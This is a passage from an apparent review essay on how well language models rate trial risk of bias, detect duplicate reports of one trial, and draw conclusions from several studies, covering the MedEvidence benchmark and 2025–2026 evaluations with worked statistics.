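The two ratings match in 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 trials, or 50.7%. But some would match even if ChatGPT had ignored the papers and handed out its 24, 21 and 30 ratings at random. Both ratings would then be "high" in 53/75 × 30/75 = 28.3% of trials. Doing the same for "low" (5.1%) and "unclear" (3.7%) brings the agreement expected by chance to 37.1%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from there towards perfect agreement:

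kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.22

By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair and values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

A program that answered "high" for every trial would have matched Cochrane in 53 of 75 cases (71%, against ChatGPT's 51%), but its kappa would have been zero.

The best-known figures on RoB 2 come from Huang, Lai and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, rate 40 trials twice each. It matched Cochrane's overall rating 57.5% of the time for the 20 trials where reviewers were assessing the effect of assignment to the intervention, and 70% for the 20 where they were assessing the effect of adherence to it. Cochrane had rated 12 of the 20 trials in the first group "some concerns", so giving that answer every time would have scored 60%. The paper's table of judgements lists all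 20 trials in the second group as high risk, so answering "high" every time would have scored 100%. These percentages are therefore poor evidence that Claude drew anything useful from the papers, though it may have done so.

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all trials fall into one category, because the agreement expected by chance is then so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive to this imbalance.

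### Papers from 2026, models from 2025

Two of the 2026 papers tested models that were more than a year old when the results came out. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues ran ChatGPT-o3 in April and May 2025 and published *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* in July 2026. They took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses, which pool study results statistically. They compared the model's RoB 2 ratings with those published in the meta-analyses and those of their own three-person panel, which had not seen the published ratings.

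The panel rated 11 trials as high risk. ChatGPT-o3 agreed on 5 of them and rated 12 others high. The original authors also agreed on 5, but rated only one other trial high. Some of the model's extra high ratings probably came from its prompt, which restricted it to what the paper reported, while the panel looked trials up in public registries.

In the September paper, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) report on o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI model that they had finished testing by February 2025. They used 29 trials from Cochrane reviews and counted only whether each rating was low or not, which makes agreement easier. The model matched 73% of Cochrane's domain ratings in a first run and 76% in a second. Again, rating every domain low would have done better, since Cochrane had rated 114 of the 145 domains (79%) low. Pooled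 across domains, the paper's counts give a kappa of about 0.3, so the model agreed with Cochrane more than chance would predict. A journal later retracted one of the 29 trials. RoB 2 is not designed to catch invented data, since reviewers answer its questions on the assumption that the trial was reported honestly.

In the preregistered study *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models from early 2025 (ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3) on 200 trials. Kappa for agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the 100 trials rated with RoB 1, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on the other 100, rated with RoB 2.

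### Newer models

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far, from the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The model rated 97 trials from one Cochrane review of community programmes to prevent mental illness. It matched 91% of the reviewers' overall ratings exactly, with a kappa of 0.78 when near misses are given partial credit.

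This may not hold elsewhere, because all the ratings came from a single review team working on similar trials. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, also did nearly as well as GPT-5 in most individual domains, with a kappa of 0.69 against 0.70 for randomisation and 0.28 against 0.31 for measurement. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the prompt or the choice of trials. The review was also published in 2023, so its ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data.

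Liang and colleagues also checked the reasons GPT-5 gave for its ratings. For about 35% of its statements, the passages retrieved from the trial report either contradicted the statement or did not contain it. GPT-5 also judged this support and saw only five passages at a time, so the search may have missed supporting text for some statements. Even so, a correct rating with an unsupported reason is of little use to a reviewer who has to defend it.

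*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ratings given by still newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, follow from the models' own answers. Each model answered the signalling questions and also rated the domains directly. The researchers then ran the answers through the RoB 2 flowcharts and compared the results with the direct ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Its domain ratings matched the flowchart results 88% of the time, but it was consistent throughout a whole assessment only 45% of the time. Most of the inconsistency was in Domain 2, where its ratings matched 58% of the time, against 88% to 99% in the other domains.

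This problem is easier to fix than errors in the model's answers, because an ordinary program can apply a flowchart perfectly. When Huang, Lai and colleagues used a program to apply the flowchart to Claude's answers, agreement with their own reviewers on the adherence version of domain 2 rose from 55% to 95%. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes software in which a model proposes answers to the signalling questions, a person checks them, and code works out the rating.

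### Where the answers go wrong

When models disagree with Cochrane reviewers, they have usually found the right sentence but misjudged it. Lai, Lin and Liu examined 74 such disagreements and attributed 55 to the model's judgement and 19 to the facts it had extracted. Specific wording seems to influence the model's judgement a lot. The model tended to record some concerns if a paper lacked the phrase "allocation concealment", even if the paper mentioned "centralized randomization", from which human reviewers inferred that nobody could have known the next assignment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake when it quoted a sentence about a random list made in Microsoft Excel and then answered that there was no information about how the list was made.

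Models do fairly well on randomisation, where the evidence is usually a sentence or two in the methods section. ChatGPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.54 on this domain, against 0.22 overall. Models usually do worst on Domain 2, which covers deviations from the intended interventions. Reviewers have to decide which version of the question applies, then whether patients departed from the plan because they were in a trial, and then whether that changed the result. Trial papers rarely discuss these points directly.

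When judging bias from missing data, Claude often used the wrong numbers of patients who had started and finished the trial, and this error affected its answers to later questions. Results for outcome measurement vary with the outcome being measured. When patients report their own pain or mood, they are the assessors, and Claude often got this wrong. That could explain why GPT-5 did badly on outcome measurement in the mental health trials.

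How well a model judges selective reporting depends on whether it has the trial's protocol. Claude matched 94% of the ratings by reviewers who had also read only the main paper, but 74% of Cochrane's. The four models Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public protocols even after correctly identifying the registration number. Giving the model the protocol along with the paper should help, even if the model's judgement is no better.

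### Why checklists produce higher agreement

Lai, Ge and colleagues had reported much higher scores in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024). On 30 trials, ChatGPT gave the correct rating 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%. They used a modified version of RoB 1 that leaves out the "unclear" option, and their prompt included rules such as answering "definitely yes" for a coin toss. They then merged the four possible answers into two. Five of the ten items ask about blinding, one each for patients, clinicians, data collectors, assessors and analysts. One sentence in a paper can answer several of these, and both models scored at least 90% on all five. ChatGPT scored 57% on the item about how the trial's researchers generated the random sequence.

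Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, found the same pattern with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They measured disagreement among the two models and human raters by entropy, which is zero when all three agree. Entropy averaged 0.17 on PEDro, a scale of yes-or-no items for physiotherapy trials, and 0.57 on RoB 2. Some of that gap arises because three raters can disagree more when choosing among three options, as in RoB 2, than between two. The rest is plausibly due to the questions. Raters using a checklist look for whether the paper reports something, while those using RoB 2 must often judge what probably happened and whether it mattered.

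Higher agreement doesn't make a checklist better at finding bias. An unblinded trial loses the same points whether the outcome is death or self-reported pain, although knowing the treatment is far more likely to distort reports of pain.

### Human reviewers disagree too

Language models' low agreement with Cochrane reviewers looks less damning given how often human reviewers disagree with each other. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached a kappa of 0.16 overall and 0.04 on domain 2. Agreement can also be low with the older tool. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports an overall kappa of 0.02 for physical therapy trials.

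The model and the original authors can be compared directly in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, because both rated the same 50 trials as the panel. These kappas also count near misses as partial agreement.

| Domain | ChatGPT-o3 and panel | Original authors and panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 2. Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 3. Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
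| 4. Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 5. Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The model was closer to the panel than the original authors were in three of the five domains. With 50 trials, the margins of error for the overall figures are wide (0.00 to 0.43 for the model, 0.15 to 0.55 for the authors), and the two figures could easily be equal.

Reviewers agree more when they first settle how to apply the tool. Vidor and colleagues cite another study by Minozzi's group in which kappa rose from −0.15, worse than chance, to 0.42 after reviewers received written instructions for applying RoB 2 to their topic. The three reviewers in Huang, Lai and colleagues' study trained together for a week and reached 0.57 on the overall rating for assignment. A model probably needs the same instructions, and a low score may partly reflect a prompt that left them out.

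"Accuracy" in these studies therefore means agreement with a particular group of people, and some of their judgements are debatable. One Cochrane team assumed that a trial had concealed its assignments because an experienced investigator had run it, though the paper did not mention concealment. A model whose rating did not rest on this assumption would lose a point. Lai, Lin and Liu found a typographical error in the Cochrane ratings for one trial. Correcting it lowered the model's score on domain 2 in the second run, because the model's rating had matched the error.

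A better test would check whether the trials that a model rates as high risk exaggerate treatment effects compared with other trials of the same question. Researchers have found such exaggeration in trials with inadequate randomisation, but none of these studies of language models looked for it.

The usual advice is to have a person check the model's ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*. They trained a small open model on more than 4,000 RoB 1 ratings, then had two clinicians separately check 161 new ratings from the model, each shown with a supporting quotation. They judged the results against the consensus of two experts, who had agreed on 149 of the 161 before discussing the rest. Neither clinician changed a correct rating to an incorrect one, but the first corrected only 13 of the model's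 42 errors, and the second corrected 18 of 43.

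## Counting separate studies: an experiment with two papers from one trial

After appraising the papers, reviewers have to work out how many studies they describe. A large trial often produces a main paper, then others on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer follow-up. The trial is the study, and each paper is a report of it. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, requires them to link all the reports of a study and count that study once. Reviewers should still keep the extra reports, which may include details of how the trial ran that are missing from the main paper.

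Reviewers often face this problem. Ebrahim, Montoya and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized trials are frequently fragmented in multiple secondary publications*, followed up 191 trials that leading journals had published in 2009. By early 2014, 88 of the trials had produced 475 further papers, and one had produced 51. Of 197 papers that the researchers examined closely, 193 tested a different hypothesis from the main paper. A search on a popular drug can easily return several papers from one trial, and a retrieval-augmented model may then base its answer on all of them.

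### What counting twice does to a result

Take an invented trial of a drug to prevent strokes, with a risk ratio of 0.74. Reviewers work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, here −0.30, because its margin of error is symmetrical. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is 0.17. The 95% interval for the risk ratio is then:

exp(−0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.17) = 0.53 to 1.03

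The interval includes 1, so the trial hasn't ruled out that the drug does nothing. Now suppose a reviewer mistakes a second paper on the same patients for another trial. The usual method weights each study by one divided by its squared standard error. The two papers get equal weight and their average is still −0.30, but the standard error shrinks:

combined standard error = 0.17 / √2 = 0.12

The interval narrows to 0.59 to 0.94 and wrongly excludes "no effect", even though the second paper adds no new patients. A GRADE assessor would underestimate the imprecision and would find no inconsistency, because both papers report the same trial.

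Double counting also changes the estimate when there are other trials. If a separate trial of the same size found no effect, counting each trial once gives a risk ratio of 0.86 (0.68 to 1.09). Counting the first trial twice gives 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99), and the drug again seems to work.

This happened with ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, found that researchers had published nine trials of it 23 times, without clear cross-references. For the most duplicated comparison, the original reports gave a number needed to treat of 6.4, the number of patients doctors had to treat to stop one from vomiting. Adding the duplicates lowered this to 4.9, making the drug look more effective, because the trials that appeared more than once had better results than the rest. Tramèr and colleagues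 call this a 23% overestimate. The estimated number of patients helped per 100 rose by 31%, from 15.6 to 20.4.

Experts also count patients twice in less obvious ways. *Overstating the evidence* (Senn, 2009) describes a review of lung drugs that included both a trial and a pooled analysis that already contained it. A retrieval-augmented model could make the same mistake when its search returns a systematic review and one of the trials in it. Another review, on antibiotics for ear infections, compared each of a trial's two long courses with the same short course. That counted the 197 patients on the short course twice, so a trial of 564 patients contributed 761. Senn reported the error to Cochrane, which had published a version of the review, and was still waiting for a correction more than two years later.

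### The migraine trials

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They built 14 "families", each with one fixed medical claim, some initial evidence for it, and further papers to add. Five families tested only whether a model could tell if a new paper reported the same trial or a separate one. Six tested whether it noticed when new evidence concerned the wrong patients or contradicted the claim, and three combined these problems.

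One family concerns the claim that erenumab, a monthly injection, reduces migraine frequency in adults with episodic migraine. The initial evidence came from the STRIVE trial, reported by Goadsby, Reuter and colleagues (2017) in *A Controlled Trial of Erenumab for Episodic Migraine*. Its 955 patients started with about eight migraine days a month, which fell by 3.2 days on the lower dose, 3.7 on the higher dose and 1.8 on placebo. The experimenters then had two papers to add. One was a later analysis of the same 955 patients, which looked at whether the drug prevents attacks or shortens them. The other was *ARISE*, by Dodick, Ashina and colleagues (2018), the main report of a separate trial with 577 participants.

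Each model did two tasks, in separate calls with no memory of each other.

1. For recognition, the model received the claim, the STRIVE report and both further papers, and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. It did this five times with the papers in one order and five times in the other.
2. For combining evidence, the model received the claim, the STRIVE report and only one of the further papers. It judged how well the evidence supported the claim and marked whether there was "independent corroboration". It did this five times for each paper.

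OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified ARISE as the independent trial in all ten recognition calls, but when it combined the evidence, it wrongly marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five calls. The results were the same in each of the other two original families of this type, on an asthma drug and a kidney drug. When the researchers added an exact copy of the initial evidence, or added nothing, GPT-5.5 never treated this as new evidence. It made the mistake only when the second paper had different text and different analyses.

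Krishna and colleagues later added two families, on early treatment for HIV and on a drug combination for lung cancer. They tested these with the ordinary prompt and with a prompt to group papers by trial before judging them. The table also covers four small open models. "None valid" means the researchers rejected all five answers because none followed the required format.

| Model | Original families in which it always identified the separate trial | Same-trial paper marked as independent, original families (valid answers) | HIV family, before and after the grouping instruction | Lung cancer family, before and after |
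|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then none valid |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | 10 of 10 | None valid | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |

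The grouping instruction removed GPT-5.5's error in both later families. GPT-5.5 still marked the separate trial as independent in every call, so it had not just stopped marking anything as independent. Ministral improved in the one family where its answers were valid, and Qwen and Gemma did not follow the instruction.

Gemma and Llama showed no gap between recognition and use in the original families, because they failed at both. On recognition, they chose correctly in five of ten calls, the score a model would get by always picking the first paper. Llama showed the opposite gap for HIV. It again got only five of ten on recognition, yet it credited the separate trial and never the follow-up paper.

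### Knowing the rule and using it

The two tasks differed in their instructions as well as their question. Krishna and colleagues stated in the recognition prompt that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent. They left this rule out of the ordinary prompt for combining evidence, and didn't define "independent corroboration" there either. Some of GPT-5.5's failure may therefore come from missing instructions.

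Their follow-up tests support the same conclusion. In the kidney family, they added a general statement to the prompt that reports from the same trial can add detail but not independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 then did not repeat its error in any of the five calls. The prompt for another family, on septic shock, also included this rule, and GPT-5.5 handled all 20 calls correctly.

GPT-5.5 also did well on the other problems, for which the ordinary prompt did contain definitions. It set aside a trial of olaparib in relapsed ovarian cancer when the claim was about first-line treatment, and it recorded the evidence as mixed when a trial of high-dose vitamin D found more falls instead of fewer. It got all 30 calls of these two kinds right.

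GPT-5.5 can apply the rule, but it did so only when reminded. A trained reviewer wouldn't need a reminder, and "independent" is a common word. Qwen has a more serious problem, because in the kidney family it kept marking the second paper as independent even when the researchers told it that both papers came from the same trial. A better prompt is unlikely to fix a checker built on Qwen.

### How much evidence this is

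The experiment involved thousands of calls, but only five families isolate the mistake. Repeating a call shows whether a model is consistent on one input, but almost nothing about other trials. For the open models, the researchers also used a setting that always picks the most likely next piece of text, so five runs should give practically the same answer. Counting those runs as five results would be a kind of double counting, and Krishna and colleagues are right to treat the family as the unit of analysis.

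GPT-5.5 made the error in most calls in all five families. The researchers picked these families to make the contrast clear, so they are not a random sample of trials. Even if they were, five out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

The results for the small models are weaker still, because half of their answers about the same-trial paper in the original families failed the format checks, for instance because a quotation didn't match the source exactly. Those answers might have been better or worse than the rest. GPT-5.5 had no rejected answers, but its results depended somewhat on wording. In a check using two orderings of the same instructions, it barely distinguished the two papers, marking the same-trial paper as independent in 16 of 20 calls and correctly crediting the separate trial in 14 of 20.

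The grouping test also added two things to the prompt at once, the instruction and labels showing which papers belonged together. The kidney test suggests that the instruction alone is enough for GPT-5.5, but it covers only one family.

It is also unclear how often the error would change a conclusion. The researchers accepted a family only if the initial evidence was enough to judge the claim, and erenumab does reduce migraines however many times one counts STRIVE. Double counting matters most when a claim is borderline, as in the invented stroke trial, and none of the families tested a borderline claim.

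Newer models may do better. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and other models on biological experiments, and found that the models tended to change their stated probabilities more than new results justified. That isn't encouraging, but the researchers did not test models on several papers from one study. Outside medicine, Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that paraphrases of the same evidence can sway models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Larger models' answers were more stable, so size probably helps.

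### Building a checker that counts studies

A developer whose checker is itself a language model needs to test its finished judgements, using papers whose origins are known. Asking the checker whether two papers from one trial are independent does not show that it counts studies correctly, because GPT-5.5 would have given the right answer and then miscounted.

A checker like SourceCheckup compares each claim with one source at a time, so it can't detect that two papers report the same trial. Both STRIVE papers support the claim about erenumab, so both would correctly pass. The mistake occurs when a reader or a later program counts the two citations as two independent confirmations.

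The safest remedy is to have an ordinary program count the studies instead of the model. Most trials now have a registration number, and a program can group papers by it before they reach the model, much as it can apply the flowcharts for risk of bias. But papers often leave the number out. *Reporting characteristics of non-primary publications of results of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2013) examined 69 secondary papers from 2009. Only 43% gave registration details, and 41% had abstracts that didn't make clear that the paper was secondary. Reporting has probably improved since, but older trials still make up much of the evidence.

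Without a trial number, reviewers compare authors, sponsors, hospitals, doses, dates and patient counts. These details can also mislead. Four of the duplicated ondansetron trials appeared under completely different authors, and some duplicates gave different patient counts. The task was easier for Krishna and colleagues' models because their inputs included whatever trial identifiers were available.

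A language model could help identify papers from the same trial, because GPT-5.5 was good at recognizing them. It could first compare the papers in pairs. A program could then group them and pass the groups, with the rule, to a second model call that weighs the evidence. Krishna and colleagues have not tested this design. It would need checking for wrong merges as well as missed matches, because treating two separate trials as one discards evidence.

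Some papers can't be cleanly classed as reporting the same study or separate ones. In *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026) describe cancer registries whose patients appear in several papers with slightly different dates or entry criteria. A reviewer who keeps only the largest paper loses the patients who appear only in the others. In *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health*, Hussein, Nevill and colleagues (2022) found no guidance on how to adjust a meta-analysis for such overlap. A checker that reports "three independent studies" in these cases gives a more exact count than a human reviewer could justify.

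## Drawing a conclusion from several studies: the MedEvidence benchmark

After finding the studies and judging how far to trust each one, reviewers must decide what they show together. Three trials of a treatment that works may each find no significant effect because each was too small. A large effect in a single trial may mean little if the trial had only twelve patients. MedEvidence, the benchmark by Polzak and colleagues, tests whether language models can handle such cases.

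### How the test works

The benchmark has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and April 2024. Annotators turned individual findings from the reviews into questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model is given the studies behind the finding, so it doesn't have to search for them. It chooses one of five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion) or "insufficient data" (no study had enough data to analyse).

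One question, from a 2015 review, is whether using a device to close a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do in people who have already had a stroke. The sources are three randomised trials. Their p-values give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

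| Trial | p-value, patients grouped by assigned treatment | p-value, patients grouped by treatment received |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSURE I (2012) | 0.37 | Not given in the model's answer |
| PC Trial (2013) | 0.34 | Not given in the model's answer |
| RESPECT (2013) | 0.08 | 0.007 |

Cochrane's answer was "no difference", and 16 of 24 models agreed. DeepSeek V3, an open model that had the best overall score, answered "uncertain effect" because of the last figure in the table. Polzak and colleagues think it overinterpreted this figure. Reviewers normally group patients by the treatment they were assigned, because patients who switch may differ from those who don't.

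### What the models got right

DeepSeek V3 matched 62.4% of Cochrane's answers (95% interval 56% to 68%) and GPT-4.1 matched 60.4%. Both models are from early 2025. DeepSeek V3 scored only 32% without the studies, so it did use them.

For the version published in 2026, three clinicians answered 20 questions each from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 72%, higher than any model's score, but the sample is so small that their lead over DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance.

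Models did better when Cochrane had rated the certainty of the evidence higher and when more of the individual studies pointed to the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies did and 41% of the time when none did. Every model did worst on questions where the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose it and often answered "no difference" instead.

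These results overlap because reviewers mostly answer "uncertain effect" when the evidence is poor, so a model that rarely gives that answer will also do badly on low-certainty evidence. The 92% figure is also partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. For a question with one study, full agreement therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly. Two clinicians later repeated this task on a sample and agreed with DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time.

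### Counting findings instead of weighing them

Reviewers call it "vote counting" to add up how many studies found an effect and how many didn't, without considering how large or reliable each study was. This works when all the studies agree but fails when the answer depends on why they differ. The benchmark scores roughly follow this pattern.

The models' written answers are better evidence. One question compared two ways of giving fluids during surgery. In one trial, major complications affected 5% of patients in one group and 15% in the other. In another, they affected 2% and 8%. Two further trials found little difference. None of the four differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4.1 concluded that the evidence "consistently shows no significant difference" and chose "no difference". Only one of the 24 models chose the correct answer, "uncertain effect". Cochrane's reviewers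 had given that answer because the trials had flaws, were too small and didn't quite match the question.

Vote counting can also miss a real effect. In each of three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders, survival did not differ significantly between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. Cochrane pooled the trials and found that continuous compressions improved survival, with a risk ratio of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46). A model answered "no difference" after looking at the three results separately.

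Pooling can do this because it narrows the margin of error. In the earlier invented stroke example, the narrowing was a mistake because both papers described the same patients, but it is correct when the papers describe different patients.

DeepSeek R1, a version of DeepSeek built to reason at length, made a similar error with two trials of donepezil, a dementia drug, in people with multiple sclerosis. In both trials, doctors' impressions of patients' thinking favoured the drug, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.097. The model treated the significant and non-significant results as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". But the second trial strengthens the case for the drug, since combining the two p-values with equal weight gives about 0.008. Cochrane's analysis also found a significant benefit.

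Vote counting doesn't explain every error, because no model reached 60% accuracy on questions with a single study. One such study found that doxepin reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The reviewers considered its 12 patients too few to support a conclusion, and all 24 models got the question wrong. In another Parkinson's trial, fatigue fell significantly on methylphenidate and non-significantly on placebo. This doesn't show that the drug worked better than placebo, and the reviewers found no difference when they compared the groups directly. Every model got this question wrong too. Combining results better wouldn't fix these errors, because in each case the models failed to appraise a single trial.

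The models probably weigh the studies to some extent. A program that only counted how many studies supported each answer would get almost nothing right when no study pointed to the correct one. DeepSeek V3 got 41% of those questions right, though some of that may come from mislabelled studies. It was also the only model to answer "uncertain effect" for a trial with 87 infants and two cases of a bowel disease, and it gave those small numbers as its reason.

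### Better prompts and medical training

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer. The model first summarised each study, including its design, population and level of evidence, then answered from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

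This was a limited test of whether instructions can help, because the prompt relied on the ranking of study designs described earlier, and most of Cochrane's evidence on treatments comes from one design, the randomised trial. The ranking places "low-quality" trials lower, but the prompt did not explain how to recognise one. A prompt based on GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty might do better.

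Additional training on medical material did not help either. Most of the medical models scored lower than the general models they were built from, but much of the gap came from long inputs. When the sources were all abstracts, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B scored 60.0%, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, the general model it was built from. When they were all full papers, HuatuoGPT scored 3.2% and Llama scored 38.1%. HuatuoGPT could take in much less text at once and often failed to give its answer in the required format. Its low overall score therefore doesn't show that medical training made it worse at judging evidence.

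### GPT-5 without the studies

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions from a much larger set of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o wrote a question and an answer ("yes", "no" or "no evidence") from each review's abstract. The two tested models then answered the questions without seeing the reviews or their studies.

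GPT-5 scored 67.8%. GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3%, slightly below the 60.6% that always answering "yes" would have scored. GPT-5 identified only 37% of the cases where the right answer was "no evidence", and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. Its ratings of evidence quality matched the labels 38.8% of the time.

This is mainly a test of memory. GPT-5 answered about 59% of questions correctly for reviews with fewer than ten citations and 79% for those with more than a hundred, probably because its training data contained more about the widely cited reviews. When Wang and Chen supplied the review's own abstract, they estimated that accuracy would rise to 93.2%. One could not expect it to be much higher, since they had checked 100 of the questions by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the review and 6 partly correct.

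Giving GPT-5 three other abstracts from PubMed raised the estimate to 75.2%. This probably overstates the gain, because the retest covered only questions that GPT-5 had got wrong, so changed answers could only raise the score. The PubMed abstracts corrected 23% of the errors, but random abstracts also corrected 10%.

Accuracy was much higher, at about 90%, when the task was to judge whether evidence supported each of a set of recommendations from the American Heart Association. This is an easier question because published recommendations usually have some support. About three-quarters of GPT-4o-mini's errors were on weak recommendations. Ten models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on guideline knowledge, but far lower when applying evidence to clinical cases.

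### Results from 2026

Later results on MedEvidence are only slightly better. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 65.7% to 66.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 models on 216 questions answerable from abstracts alone.

In their main experiment, they gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the trial abstracts from Cochrane reviews and asked each question twice in the same words. The two answers reached the same conclusion about 76% of the time. When one version asked whether the treatment worked and the other whether it didn't, agreement fell to 72%. Much of the disagreement therefore occurred even without a change in wording. Some of it may come from the model that classified the answers.

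In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest when given all the right abstracts, with 3.16 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, the models wrote conclusions to match, so their scores fell to about 1. The researchers call this a critical vulnerability. That seems a little harsh, since a careful reader with only those abstracts would have reached the same conclusions. But a clinician who knew the subject would probably have been suspicious that every study contradicted established practice.

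The most current results come from SciConBench, by Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. Models search the web themselves and write a paragraph in answer to a Cochrane review's question. The main test used 268 reviews that came out after the models' training data ended. The researchers split each paragraph into single facts and scored it in two ways:

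precision = share of the model's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the model's paragraph covers

The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a paragraph contains ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts one, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it also covers four of the review's ten facts, F1 is 0.42.

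The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 when the Cochrane review was blocked and 0.508 when it wasn't. GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411 with the review blocked, so newer models have improved but still miss much of what the reviewers concluded. In a sample of 20 records of models at work, 18 showed errors in drawing the conclusion, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was, while only 6 showed errors in finding or choosing sources.

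These scores understate how well the models did. Precision falls when a model's output includes a true fact that the review doesn't mention, and two doctors agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported or contradicted a fact. Jung and colleagues confirmed that the reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, but they didn't test a second team of experts, who would probably choose different facts and score well below 0.95.

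Models may now be better at reading one paper than at comparing several. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from single papers on microbes and cancer. However, the paper lists spotting contradictions and criticising methods among the skills that still need work.

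### Cochrane as the answer key

All these Cochrane-based scores measure agreement with a review, and the reviewers usually had more information than the models. The models had only the abstracts for 215 of the 329 articles in MedEvidence. Abstracts rarely explain who knew which treatment each patient received or why patients dropped out, so the models often had no way to detect problems with either. The strongest models usually did better with full papers, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points.

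But having the full text did not always help. All 24 models had the full paper for one question and still answered it wrong. The question was whether daily testing in schools led to more coronavirus infections than isolating pupils' contacts for ten days. The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because many test results were missing and the margin of error was wide.

Reviews also go out of date. In 2017, two new trials and a longer follow-up of RESPECT found fewer strokes in patients whose heart defect had been closed. The correct answer in MedEvidence is still that the procedure makes no difference, though someone who asks about it today should not be told that. This scoring is fair because the models receive only the three older trials, but in a test like Wang and Chen's, a model trained on the newer ones could unfairly lose a point for using them. Jung and colleagues cite research showing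 that most Cochrane reviews keep the same conclusions when updated, so outdated answers probably affect a minority of questions.

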